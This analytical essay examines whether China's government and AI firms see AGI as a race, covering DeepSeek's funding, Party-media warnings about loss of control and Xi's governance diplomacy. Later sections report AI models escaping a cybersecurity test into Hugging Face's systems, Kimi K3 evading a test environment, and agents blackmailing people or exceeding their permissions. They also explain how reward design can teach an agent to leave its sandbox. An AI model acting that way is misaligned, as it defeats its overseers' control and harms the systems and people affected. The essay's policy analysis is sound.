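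Several Chinese companies describe a slower loop. Zhang Peng wants to build a model that understands language and images, give it "hands and feet", and let it learn from the results of its actions. Wu argues that a model has to interact with the physical world to complete the loop, because a fixed collection of data contains only what people have already expressed. If so, progress would depend partly on robots, factories and cars, which can't run a thousand times faster than they do now, and an early lead in software would be worth less.

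Qian suspects that this theory appeals partly because chips are scarce. A company that can't match American computing power has good reason to prefer a route where it matters less. But Liang doesn't share the theory. He calls world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence and expects self-improving AI to come before capable robots. That sequence is close to the American one, so Chinese companies don't share a view that analysts could attribute to the state.

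In November 2026 jacquesthibs gave his impression that Chinese AI companies were "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. The two examples he mentions alongside it, from Zhipu and Tencent, are about recursive self-improvement, which many Americans expect to lead to superintelligence. The examples support his impression only if the speakers expect self-improvement to level off near human ability or to take a very long time.

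Zhang Peng's 2025 interview offers better support. He said that by 2030 AI might surpass people in one or several respects but would probably still fall "far short in many areas" (Free Malaysia Today, *China’s Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*, 2025). Liang's four-hour investor meeting also fits, because the dangers of AGI never came up. Someone who expected machines to far surpass people would probably have mentioned those dangers, though perhaps not while trying to raise money.

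Wu's final goal is an obvious counterexample, as is Tang Jie's description of Zhipu's research as concerned with superintelligence and "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI that is more capable than people. So Chinese companies accept the idea of superintelligence, but they may not expect it to follow quickly from AGI. If so, and if officials learn about AI mainly from these people, Beijing is hearing less about sudden, permanent advantage than Washington hears from American companies.

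### How companies and the state influence each other

Licensing is the most routine form of control. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but waited months for the internet regulator to finish its rules and approve a public release. The delay is only moderate evidence that Beijing isn't racing, though the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate treats it as proof, because a company without a licence for a public chatbot can still train a better model in private. It does show that officials worried about what a chatbot might say were willing to let Chinese companies lose time with customers.

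Officials can also restrict which models companies release openly. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models, according to Chatham House. The Party has cells inside companies as well. Its rules call for one in any workplace with at least three Party members, and the law requires companies to let them operate. A cell can pass instructions to managers and information back to the Party, but car makers and supermarkets also have cells, so a cell in an AI company isn't evidence of a policy on AGI.

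Zhipu took money from several state-led funds in March 2025. A few months later, OpenAI described the company as an extension of Beijing's efforts to spread Chinese AI abroad. Zhang said that Zhipu was "flattered" and that its foreign expansion was "normal business". Both descriptions may be accurate, since a company can earn money abroad in ways the government also likes.

Companies seem to make concessions on chips to keep the state happy. Liang told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 processors. He said DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips" elsewhere, and that it bought from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware. In effect, an AGI company was spending part of its budget on the state's goal of self-reliance.

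Founders can also try to influence officials. Premier Li Qiang invited Yan Junjie to a meeting in 2026, weeks after MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong. Such meetings let a founder explain what AI may soon be able to do, and they let the government be photographed with a successful company. Outsiders can't easily tell which purpose mattered more.

### What DeepSeek got from Beijing after January 2025

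Liang spoke at a symposium on 20 January 2025 where Li Qiang collected opinions on the draft of that year's government work report, according to Zhao (2025) of the state broadcaster CGTN. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, so officials had invited him before R1 made the company famous abroad.

Within weeks Liang also attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and private entrepreneurs. Hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and the car maker BYD got the best seats. ChinaTalk's sceptic sees the meeting mostly as a message that the government's crackdown on technology companies was over. He recalls that an earlier premier praised Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, but that this did not protect Alibaba when regulators took action against it years later.

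The final work report promoted AI Plus, the "extensive application" of large models, and phones and computers with AI. ChinaTalk's sceptic concludes that if Liang hoped to persuade Li to push for AGI, he failed. The report fits that conclusion, but Liang may not have asked for anything of the kind. He was turning away outside investors at the time, including Tencent and Alibaba, because he feared they might change how DeepSeek worked, according to GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now*.

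Officials then focused on getting people to use DeepSeek's existing models. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), leaders were apparently surprised by their developers' success, invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings, and encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster. Government offices and businesses rushed to connect DeepSeek's models to their internal systems. Much of this was a fad, and it didn't necessarily bring DeepSeek income, because anyone could run the models on their own machines without paying it.

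State money came more than a year later, in two funding rounds:

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share | 2% | About 27% |
| From the national AI fund | About 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Largest investor or investors | Liang himself, with about 20 billion yuan | Tencent and the battery maker CATL, with 10 billion yuan each |

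The second column's breakdown comes from The Information, and the first round's total comes from 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. People had speculated that the state's chip fund would lead the first round, but Liang led it himself and kept control. Outside investors put their money into partnerships that carry no votes in the company. In the first round, the exception was the national AI fund, which invested outside the partnership that Liang manages.

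State investors put roughly 28 billion yuan into the second funding round of DeepSeek, which says it exists to build AGI. But only 1 billion of that came from the national AI fund. Most of the rest came from state-backed businesses, and at least one of them also does other business with DeepSeek: CITIC Securities is preparing its stock-market listing, according to 郑.

The state first responded to DeepSeek by promoting applications, and only later provided substantial money for AGI research. The money gave the state a financial interest in Liang's success but apparently little formal say over what he works on. Beijing would presumably have asked for voting rights if it had wanted to direct a national AGI effort through DeepSeek.

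### What private ambition says about state policy

The Jamestown Foundation treats Wu's remarks as evidence of what the Party-state believes. Hannas and colleagues go further in their study of Wuhan. They say that the national government shares DeepSeek's aim, and they treat the company's emergence as confirmation that China and the United States are in an AGI race. DeepSeek's emergence can't confirm that, because Liang set the goal, paid for the work himself and refused outside money before Beijing had invested anything. If Carnegie is right that R1 surprised China's leaders, they are unlikely to have been directing the work.

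Founders' pursuit of AGI isn't entirely separate from the state either, because large companies in China need official tolerance to survive. Liang told investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails. ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, given how much power the Party has over a small laboratory. That power would matter even more if DeepSeek succeeded. Officials could stop it from releasing a model or demand access for the armed forces, and Liang would have little chance of refusing.

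Beijing can therefore get a serious attempt at AGI without adopting AGI as a goal or spending much money. Private investors and Liang bear most of the risk, while the state collects taxes and useful models and can take more control later. This would suit leaders who were unsure whether AGI was possible, as well as leaders who wanted AGI but preferred not to alarm Washington, so we can't tell from the arrangement what they believe.

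Open release is a poor way to win a race, however. Liang seems to assume that AGI itself will be open. If DeepSeek built and published it, American companies could download it the same day. The talks about foreign downloads show that officials are thinking about such releases, though they may be worried about ordinary commercial secrets.

Like Chinese companies, American companies set the pace of AI development in their country and have goals that the government never chose. But some have encouraged the government to see AGI as a contest. OpenAI has told Washington that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written hopefully about a world led by the United States if it gets there first. When American officials repeat such arguments, the companies' beliefs become at least part of state policy. Tang Jie has said that Zhipu aims to "lead the world", and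 Liang spoke of a "historic mission" in connection with China's dependence on foreign hardware, but neither remark amounts to telling Xi that he must beat the Americans to AGI or lose everything.

Chinese companies also had far less money in early 2025, and ChinaTalk's sceptic relied heavily on this at the time. Apart from DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, no major Chinese AI start-up was then worth more than $3.3 billion. By mid-June 2026 Zhipu was worth $95 billion, Moonshot $30 billion and MiniMax nearly $18 billion. DeepSeek's second funding round valued it at 615.5 billion yuan, or about $92 billion. Investors are now willing to pay for Chinese AGI research. Founders need the state's money less as a result, so the lack of a large state programme is slightly weaker evidence of official indifference than it was in early 2025.

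## Warnings in Party media that advanced AI could escape human control

Writers in Communist Party media have started to talk about losing control of AGI, a risk that Chinese founders who want AGI rarely discuss in public. In November 2026 a contributor to *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theoretical journal, warned that AI might come to threaten human survival.

If China's leaders share the fear that advanced AI could escape human control, they must consider AGI a real possibility rather than a Silicon Valley fantasy. It's much harder to say what they would do about it. They have a reason to hold back if they think Chinese restraint would make a disaster less likely. But if they expect the Americans to carry on regardless, they may hurry to protect themselves.

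The fear of losing control of AGI also weakens the reason to race for it. AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage only if the owner could control it. Someone who thinks it might well escape should expect less from being first, and should worry about the United States losing control of AGI as well as about it winning the race.

### What Qing Yuan wrote

The *Qiushi* article, which appeared on 16 November under the name Qing Yuan (青原), is mostly about international cooperation. Its title, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), means "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance".

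Qing Yuan begins with four difficulties. AI keeps changing, which makes it hard to regulate. Its dangers cross borders. Poor countries are falling behind, since a few rich ones have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the venture capital. And countries disagree about ethics. Europe and the United States start from individual rights, while developing countries put more weight on the public interest and their right to develop.

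The warning comes in the passage on dangers that cross borders, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan calls what follows more alarming still, and makes three claims in one sentence:

- 前沿模型已有脱离人类约束的迹象: "frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints";
- 人工智能在智能爆发的过程中有可能发展出与人类预期不一致的目标: "in an intelligence explosion, AI may develop goals inconsistent with human expectations";
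- 甚至可能出现威胁人类生存的重大安全风险: "major safety risks that threaten human survival may even emerge".

The first claim is stated as fact and the other two as possibilities, with the word "even" marking survival as the extreme case. The conclusion in the next sentence is that no country can manage such risks alone.

Qing Yuan then criticises the existing arrangements, saying that international standards take years to negotiate and that the United Nations, the summits and the industry groups don't coordinate. Qing Yuan also criticises some countries, without naming them, for repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations.

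Qing Yuan's proposals start from four points in Xi Jinping's July speech in Shanghai. Governments should share tools for detecting risks and tracing software flaws, set red lines, and keep AI under human control. They should also leave room for industry to experiment, let each country choose how to regulate, and give poorer countries computing power and training. Qing Yuan does not ask anyone to slow AI development, and ends by comparing AI to a "thousand-*li* horse", a legendary steed that people should learn to ride.

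These remedies are oddly mild for a danger to human survival. Because rival countries distrust one another, Qing Yuan proposes that they start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The topics for longer talks include autonomous weapons and data protection but not the training or testing of frontier models, and Qing Yuan does not specify what the red lines are. Starting with easy subjects is a normal way to build trust between governments, but a writer mainly worried about an intelligence explosion would probably have mentioned the laboratories where one might begin.

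### "Explosion" or "burst"

Qing Yuan uses the term *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), which jacquesthibs translates as "intelligence explosion", the English term for a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that build better AI systems. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it as the looser "intelligence burst".

The looser reading is possible because *baofa* is an everyday word, used for volcanoes, wars, epidemics and a person's hidden energy. Chinese has a different word, *baozha* (爆炸), for a bomb exploding. A "burst" of intelligence could therefore mean just the current rush of new models, without any loop in which AI improves itself.

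The rest of the article supports the stronger reading. Qing Yuan describes AI as able to "iterate" by itself, and writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuing self-evolution, which makes their limits hard to predict. Chinese regulators are also familiar with the idea of a sudden jump in ability. However, Qing Yuan neither defines the term nor explains how the process would work, so the author may not have the American theory in mind.

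The warning about survival holds under either translation of the phrase. The choice matters more for the question of a race, because a small lead could become permanent if AI improves itself, while a general burst of progress in many countries would give the early leader no such advantage. The Chinese text supports translating the phrase as "explosion", but it does not support crediting Beijing with the whole American theory of decisive advantage.

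### Who Qing Yuan is, and how much the name counts

Qing Yuan is apparently a pen name. Party publications often use pen names to hide the institution behind an article. Tsai Wen-hsuan, a political scientist at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, explains in *中共內部的政治暗碼* that departments and leaders set up writing groups to make their views known without openly speaking for themselves. The groups' pen names are usually puns. "Zhong Zuwen", for example, sounds like a person's name but abbreviates "writing group of the Central Organisation Department", the body that manages Party appointments.

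"Qing Yuan" means "green plain" and isn't an obvious abbreviation of anything. *Qiushi* gives no job or employer for the author, so readers can't tell whether a ministry, the journal's staff or a single scholar wrote the warning. If a writing group for the state security or foreign ministry wrote it, the article would be good evidence of what that ministry thinks.

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan calls the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, while others may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

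These judgements are compatible. Sheehan is comparing the article with what Party outlets have printed before, and by that standard the words "threaten human survival" in *Qiushi* are new. But an article under a pen name ranks well below a speech by Xi or a decision of the Central Committee, and this one doesn't even carry the byline of the journal's editorial department. The safest inference is that editors at the Central Committee's journal thought it acceptable to tell officials that AI might threaten human survival, which they would hardly have done if they believed the top leaders found the idea ridiculous.

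*Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning word for word on 27 November, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). Less than half a minute later, it posted Qing Yuan's proposals separately as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). Both pieces direct readers to the original, so the website was promoting an article from its own journal. This repetition doesn't pass Wang's test for a new phrase, which is whether other people take it up. But it shows that the editors were still happy with the sentence eight days after Xi met President Trump and discussed AI.

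### Regulators had described the danger two years earlier

The idea had appeared in China before Party media published it. In September 2024 China issued an AI safety framework under the guidance of its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says the framework's drafters would not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control.

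In the second version, a year later, the regulator added that this might follow a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. So the main elements of Qing Yuan's sentence had already appeared in official or semi-official documents, though engineers and compliance staff read these more than provincial Party secretaries do.

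The third version came out in September 2026, with an English text. Its drafters warned that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" and called for vigilance about the possibility that it could exceed human control, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). This warning makes it more likely that *baofa*, used two months later, meant something close to an explosion.

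### Superintelligence as a life form, AI as a tool

Chinese scholars who write about the danger in Party media disagree about what AI is. Zeng Yi, who researches brain-inspired AI and runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, discussed superintelligence with Peng Fei, a commentator at the *People's Daily*. The newspaper published their conversation in January 2026 as *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), and China Daily published English excerpts in February as *Superintelligence development* (2026).

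Zeng distinguishes sharply between AGI and superintelligence. He describes AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has broad uses. Superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and behave more like a living thing, with thoughts that people might not understand. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could make the result catastrophic.

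He expects today's main method of teaching models human values to fail for superintelligence. In that method, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the preferred ones. He would rather AI develop its own empathy and moral intuition than obey rules imposed from outside, but he doesn't explain in the excerpts how to achieve this or check that it worked. He warns against an arms race and thinks it "better to slow down a bit" to build a safe foundation. He adds that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development.

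Of the Chinese writers discussed here, Zeng comes closest to the American researchers who want a slowdown. But he distinguishes superintelligence from AGI, so a government could consistently accept everything he says about superintelligence and still pursue AGI as a useful tool. China Daily printed a note that Zeng's views weren't necessarily its own.

Yang Jianlei's June 2026 essay in *Red Flag Manuscript*, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, takes the opposite view. Yang denies that AI is "digital life". He writes that people want a technical system that extends human abilities and the will of society, not a second "mind" independent of them. He counts panic about machines replacing people and blind faith in algorithms among the misconceptions that could lead to strategic mistakes. He argues that AI has no will, values or moral responsibility, and that in Marxist theory it is an instrument of production.

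The Party's theoretical press published an essay in June arguing that AI is a tool that people wrongly imagine as a creature, and another in November saying that AI might develop goals of its own. Editors would probably not have published essays with such different emphases if the leadership had settled on a line about superintelligence. Both essays, however, call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which is established policy.

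In August, Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, went further than Yang. In *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026), a set of essays in the Jiangsu journal *Qunzhong*, he argued that AI already reasons more rigorously than the strongest human brain, and asked whether people could avoid handing over their place as rulers of the world. He thinks AI still lacks intuition, but leaves open whether it always will. He argues that people must first learn to treat one another humanely, because AI learns from them, and that relations with AI will be complex and dangerous until they do. His essay answers a question that Xi had posed in Shanghai a few weeks earlier, so it may reflect scholars' response to a cue from the top more than spontaneous alarm.

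### Fang Binxing's four limits

Fang Binxing, the computer scientist often called the father of China's internet firewall, argued at a Chinese conference on large models on 20 November that AI doesn't need a mind to escape human control. Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) reports that he sees no evidence of consciousness or feelings in AI, but thinks an agent that can plan and revise its goals may still treat human interference as an obstacle.

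Fang blames the way developers train agents. Older models learned from a measure of error that kept them close to a standard procedure, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the result. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gains ten points for finishing a task and loses three for leaving its test environment. If it can finish only by leaving, it gains seven points overall by doing so, and training will teach it to leave. The designer can raise the penalty, but only after thinking of the act that should be forbidden.

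Fang proposes four limits:

- an agent may plan for itself, but not rewrite its final goal;
- it may improve itself, but not approve its own evolution;
- it may use resources, but not set up a loop in which it keeps acquiring more;
- it may use tools, but not extend its own permissions.

Fang's second limit is the most relevant to AGI because it permits self-improvement as long as a person approves each step. A company trying to automate AI research could follow that rule and would be slowed only by the time the approvals took. If Beijing made the four limits law, it would be regulating the development of AGI without banning it.

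His examples include OpenAI's agents exceeding their permissions and experiments in which AI agents blackmailed people. These involve existing systems, so an official can worry a great deal about them without having an opinion on whether machines will one day match people at most intellectual work. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans interpret every safety incident as part of a story about whether AGI is close, whereas China's political leaders haven't been drawn to that conclusion for years and judge new evidence without it. If Sheehan is right, Beijing might respond to an escaped agent by writing rules for agents without mentioning AGI.

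### The attack on Hugging Face as a Chinese story

Party writers got a real case in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 24 July, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), roughly "Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"

Zhong explains the event by comparing the models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. In Zhong's account, the models meant no harm but had one goal and enough tools to reach it. Hundreds of small, harmless steps, Zhong argues, can add up to something the designer never imagined. Zhong also describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, and quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes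 control completely. Zhong cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun for the opposing view, but concludes that more and more people consider the risk real.

Zhong blames American policy, writing that Washington lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety, and cites the incident as proof. Zhong faults Europe for the opposite, regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation. The answer, Zhong argues, is "by no means" to refuse AI, but to govern it faster while developing it. This position is convenient for China because it sits between the approaches Zhong criticizes in its two rivals.

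The explanation is convenient but could still be right, and Chinese systems can also evade their tests. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Thorbecke also mentions a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Liang did not mention such dangers in his long talk to investors, but his researchers are evidently aware of them.

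### When fear argues for speed

In September, researchers at Anthropic warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. In *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, Cowhig (2026) translates a report on the warning from the *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, which ran it under the headline "Doomsday Warning". The newspaper soon attacked Anthropic's proposal to slow development as a "Cold War" tactic. Beijing dismissed some of the American alarm as "fearmongering", which Thorbecke attributes to a belief that calls for a slowdown are meant to hold China back.

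On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI's dangers. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that he lists six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that the essay doesn't mention human extinction. Chen's first concern is that people will use deepfakes and influence campaigns to destroy social stability, and his second is cyberattacks and stolen data.

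Chen runs a ministry and writes under his own name, so his essay is better evidence than Qing Yuan's of what the security services fear most. He also names advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, as a threat to China's critical infrastructure. A government that fears attack by American AI has an obvious reason to move quickly to get equally good models for finding and repairing its own weaknesses, whether or not it believes in AGI.

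Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that Americans were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel it too, though he acknowledged a need for balance. Xu sells chips to those developers, so he would gain if they took the advice, but the difference in experience he described is real. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories think American ones are dealing with the hard problems of alignment and security, and that they can piggyback on the results. Laboratories that expect this have little reason to delay their own work until those problems are solved.

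### Concern, criticism and diplomacy

Qing Yuan's sentence has three plausible explanations: people in the leadership are worried, the Party wants to discredit American companies, or *Qiushi* was making the case for China's diplomatic proposals.

A wish to criticize American companies explains Zhong Yan's July piece much better than it explains Qing Yuan's November article, which refers only to "frontier models" and does not name OpenAI or any other developer. The first clause of the article's warning probably alludes to the Hugging Face incident, but a propagandist who wanted readers to blame Americans would have said so. The article does complain about unnamed countries, but over export controls and exclusive clubs rather than careless laboratories.

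Most of the article is about diplomacy. Its warning about survival is followed immediately by the claim that no country can cope alone. Qing Yuan praises WAICO, the World AI Cooperation Organization that China launched in Shanghai in 2026, and wants countries to oppose the overuse of national security as an argument, which would include the American case for chip controls. The issue came out three days before Xi met Trump. The timing may be a coincidence, since the journal appears twice a month, but an article about global AI governance would have been useful that week whatever its author privately believed.

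Yet Beijing could have made the same diplomatic proposals without the clause about human survival, by citing deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons, which already cross borders. The clause also works against Beijing, because readers who accept that AI may threaten human survival will find it harder to dismiss Anthropic's call to slow down as a Cold War tactic. *Qiushi*'s decision to print it anyway is the best reason to think that some real concern lies behind it. That concern can coexist with the diplomatic motive, and it could be held by officials who advise the leadership, not necessarily by Xi himself.

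Even if the concern is sincere, it is little evidence of whether China's leaders see AGI as a race. Someone who holds it believes AI might one day escape human control, and so is less likely to be completely indifferent to AGI. But they need not believe that AGI is near, that China should build it, or that the first country to do so would dominate the rest. Qing Yuan doesn't use the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

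### What China asks of its own developers

Beijing's treatment of Chinese companies would be better evidence of which explanation is right than more articles would. Beijing gives up nothing by talking about global risk, but a rule that delayed DeepSeek or Moonshot would be a sacrifice, which a government would make only if it thought the danger was real.

| If the warnings mainly reflect | Expect Beijing to |
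|---|---|
| Real concern about losing control | Make Chinese frontier developers pass outside tests, report escapes and stop training when a model fails |
| Criticism of American firms | Publicise American incidents and keep quiet about similar Chinese ones |
| Support for diplomacy | Press for international bodies while asking little of its own laboratories |

In May 2026, China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which The Straits Times describes as more specific than the earlier frameworks. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These duties concern how agents behave in use, so a developer could meet them all and still train a much more capable model in private.

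Outside testing is mainly optional. Chinese standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from third parties, and provide for independent researchers to audit open models. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China hasn't proposed this. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

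None of the measures in that survey sets a level of capability at which a Chinese developer must stop, or requires official approval before a large training run. The licences for public chatbots are binding, but they grew out of worries about content and public opinion. A rule about losing control would fit most naturally in the law that officials are now studying. If that law passes with Fang's four limits and penalties for breaking them, it will be much harder to argue that the warning in *Qiushi* was meant only for foreigners.

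## What Beijing tells foreign governments about AI competition and control

Beijing has more reason to make itself look good when it addresses foreigners than when it instructs its own officials. It wants customers for Chinese AI, support at the United Nations and fewer American export controls. Its diplomatic statements are therefore poor evidence of what its leaders privately expect from AGI, but better evidence of what it wants from other countries. Some also contain offers that another government could test.

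Much of Beijing's current message to foreign governments dates from the 2025 World AI Conference, an annual state-organised event in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference on 26 July, and China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day, calling on countries to cooperate in developing and regulating AI. The White House had published its own plan, titled "Winning the Race", three days earlier. According to Chatham House, the Chinese plan's principles include helping developing countries get real access to AI. China also proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation, which it launched a year later.

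### Four questions and four proposals

Xi opened the conference on 17 July 2026. He had never attended in person since it began in 2018, according to *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026). In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He then asks how people should get along with machines that think, how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the divide keeps widening.

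Only the question about thinking machines comes close to the subject of AGI. The official English refers to "thinking machines" as if they already existed. In a more literal translation published by the newsletter Sinocism, Xi (2026), *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the question begins "when machines begin to think". The Chinese verb has no tense, so Xi could mean that machines already think or that they may one day. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati connects the question to an old theme of Chinese policy, that people working alongside intelligent machines will make the economy grow. This goal is very different from winning a race to build a machine that can replace people.

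Xi's proposals to other governments were these:

1. They should encourage open-source AI, share the technology and apply it in old and new industries.
2. They should pass laws, monitor risks, prepare for emergencies and keep AI under human control. They should also oppose "overstretching the national security concept".
3. They should protect the diversity of civilisations and base AI's values on those that humanity has in common.
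4. They should give the United Nations an important role, bring their rules and technical standards closer together, and help developing countries build up their own abilities.

The first proposal closely resembles what Xi tells Chinese officials. He wants other countries to upgrade traditional industries, develop emerging ones and plan for future ones, much as he wants Chinese provinces to. He repeats this theme at home, so a wish to please foreigners can't explain it, and this part of the speech gives the adoption reading some support.

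Xi called AI a "rare, historic opportunity" and a fine steed that should gallop with "both speed and stability". He did not ask anyone to slow down. The English text does not contain the terms "AGI", "superintelligence", "race" or "competition".

### The warning of a "new historical injustice"

In his fourth proposal, Xi said that helping the Global South would prevent a "new historical injustice in AI". He did not say what the old injustice was, but analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) connect the phrase to the familiar Chinese story about the harm done by missing earlier technological revolutions.

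This is the closest Xi came in Shanghai to the American belief that an early lead in AI could last. Someone who fears a repeat of the nineteenth century thinks that latecomers to a technology may suffer for generations. But several countries industrialised in that century, over many decades, and China eventually recovered. Xi also proposes wider access to AI as the remedy, which would make little sense if he thought one country would win outright and shut out the rest.

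The phrase also lets China present its own complaint as one it shares with Senegal or Pakistan. Xi avoided naming Washington, but American chip controls are an obvious example of a rich country keeping AI technology from others. Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, thinks such appeals carry weight with governments that have no leading AI companies of their own, which is most of them. But she also thinks China's claim to belong to the developing world looks weaker as its economic power grows, and she doubts that its respect for other cultures would extend to Taiwan, which is building a language model on Taiwanese data to reduce its dependence on Chinese ones.

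### What "human control" could mean

Xi told the conference that AI must always be under human control and that governments should keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, although in January he had raised it as a risk of future technologies in general. Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", which Arcesati sees as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves as well as about how people use them.

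She doesn't think the speech shows that China's leaders share the worries of international safety researchers. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in *Qiushi* the day before defined human control broadly to include preserving people's own judgement and power.

Chatham House says more bluntly that human control in China effectively means control by Party bodies such as the internet regulator, and that Beijing's vision resists a form of AGI in which models train themselves into a superintelligence that nobody controls. The second claim goes beyond Xi's speech, which mentioned neither AGI nor models that train themselves. But it is consistent with the first, because a Party that insists on controlling companies, newspapers and the army would hardly exempt a machine more capable than its own officials.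 The Party could hold that view without having studied the technical arguments.

Xi's phrase rules out very little, because Beijing could build AGI as fast as possible and still sincerely say that it wanted AGI to obey people.

### What WAICO is and what it can do

WAICO, the organisation China proposed in 2025, began with 29 member countries on 16 July, the day before Xi spoke. Chatham House describes all the founding members, including Russia, as countries of the Global South. It also names Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Senegal and Pakistan as members. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly by adding developing countries.

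Washington has its own list, with 35 countries behind the American AI Opportunity Statement, according to AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026), a Reuters report. A person familiar with the American position said Kazakhstan is the only country on both lists. Governments are therefore already dividing into two groups, even though Xi had asked for a single framework based on consensus.

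Xi describes WAICO's job as promoting AI development and governance, and Chatham House expects Beijing to use it to draft rules and set norms. Neither describes any power to inspect laboratories, punish members or stop a company from training a model. Because the United States is not a member, WAICO has no authority over the companies that lead the field. It could still help Chinese companies sell abroad if dozens of countries adopt technical standards that suit Chinese models.

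Xi also made pledges on China's own behalf:

- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years;
- centres for applying AI, run with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and BRICS;
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather.

These pledges are modest. There are well over a hundred developing countries, so 5,000 places come to fewer than ten a year for each. But a poor country can use a weather warning immediately, and none of the pledges requires China to hand over its best chips or reveal how its laboratories work.

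Writing in the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organisations have not been particularly successful. She thinks WAICO's offer is more attractive than most, because many countries can't afford the leading American models and don't want to follow rules they had no part in writing. But she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is working.

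### The September agreement in Washington

Beijing's talks with Washington have produced less than its diplomacy with developing countries. After his visit to Beijing in May 2026, Trump said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. When asked what kind, he said they were the standard ones "that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026).

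Chinese and US officials held the first AI dialogue in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), but gave no details of what either side said about AI. Including the dialogue in trade negotiations suggests that both governments saw AI partly as a matter of chips and market access.

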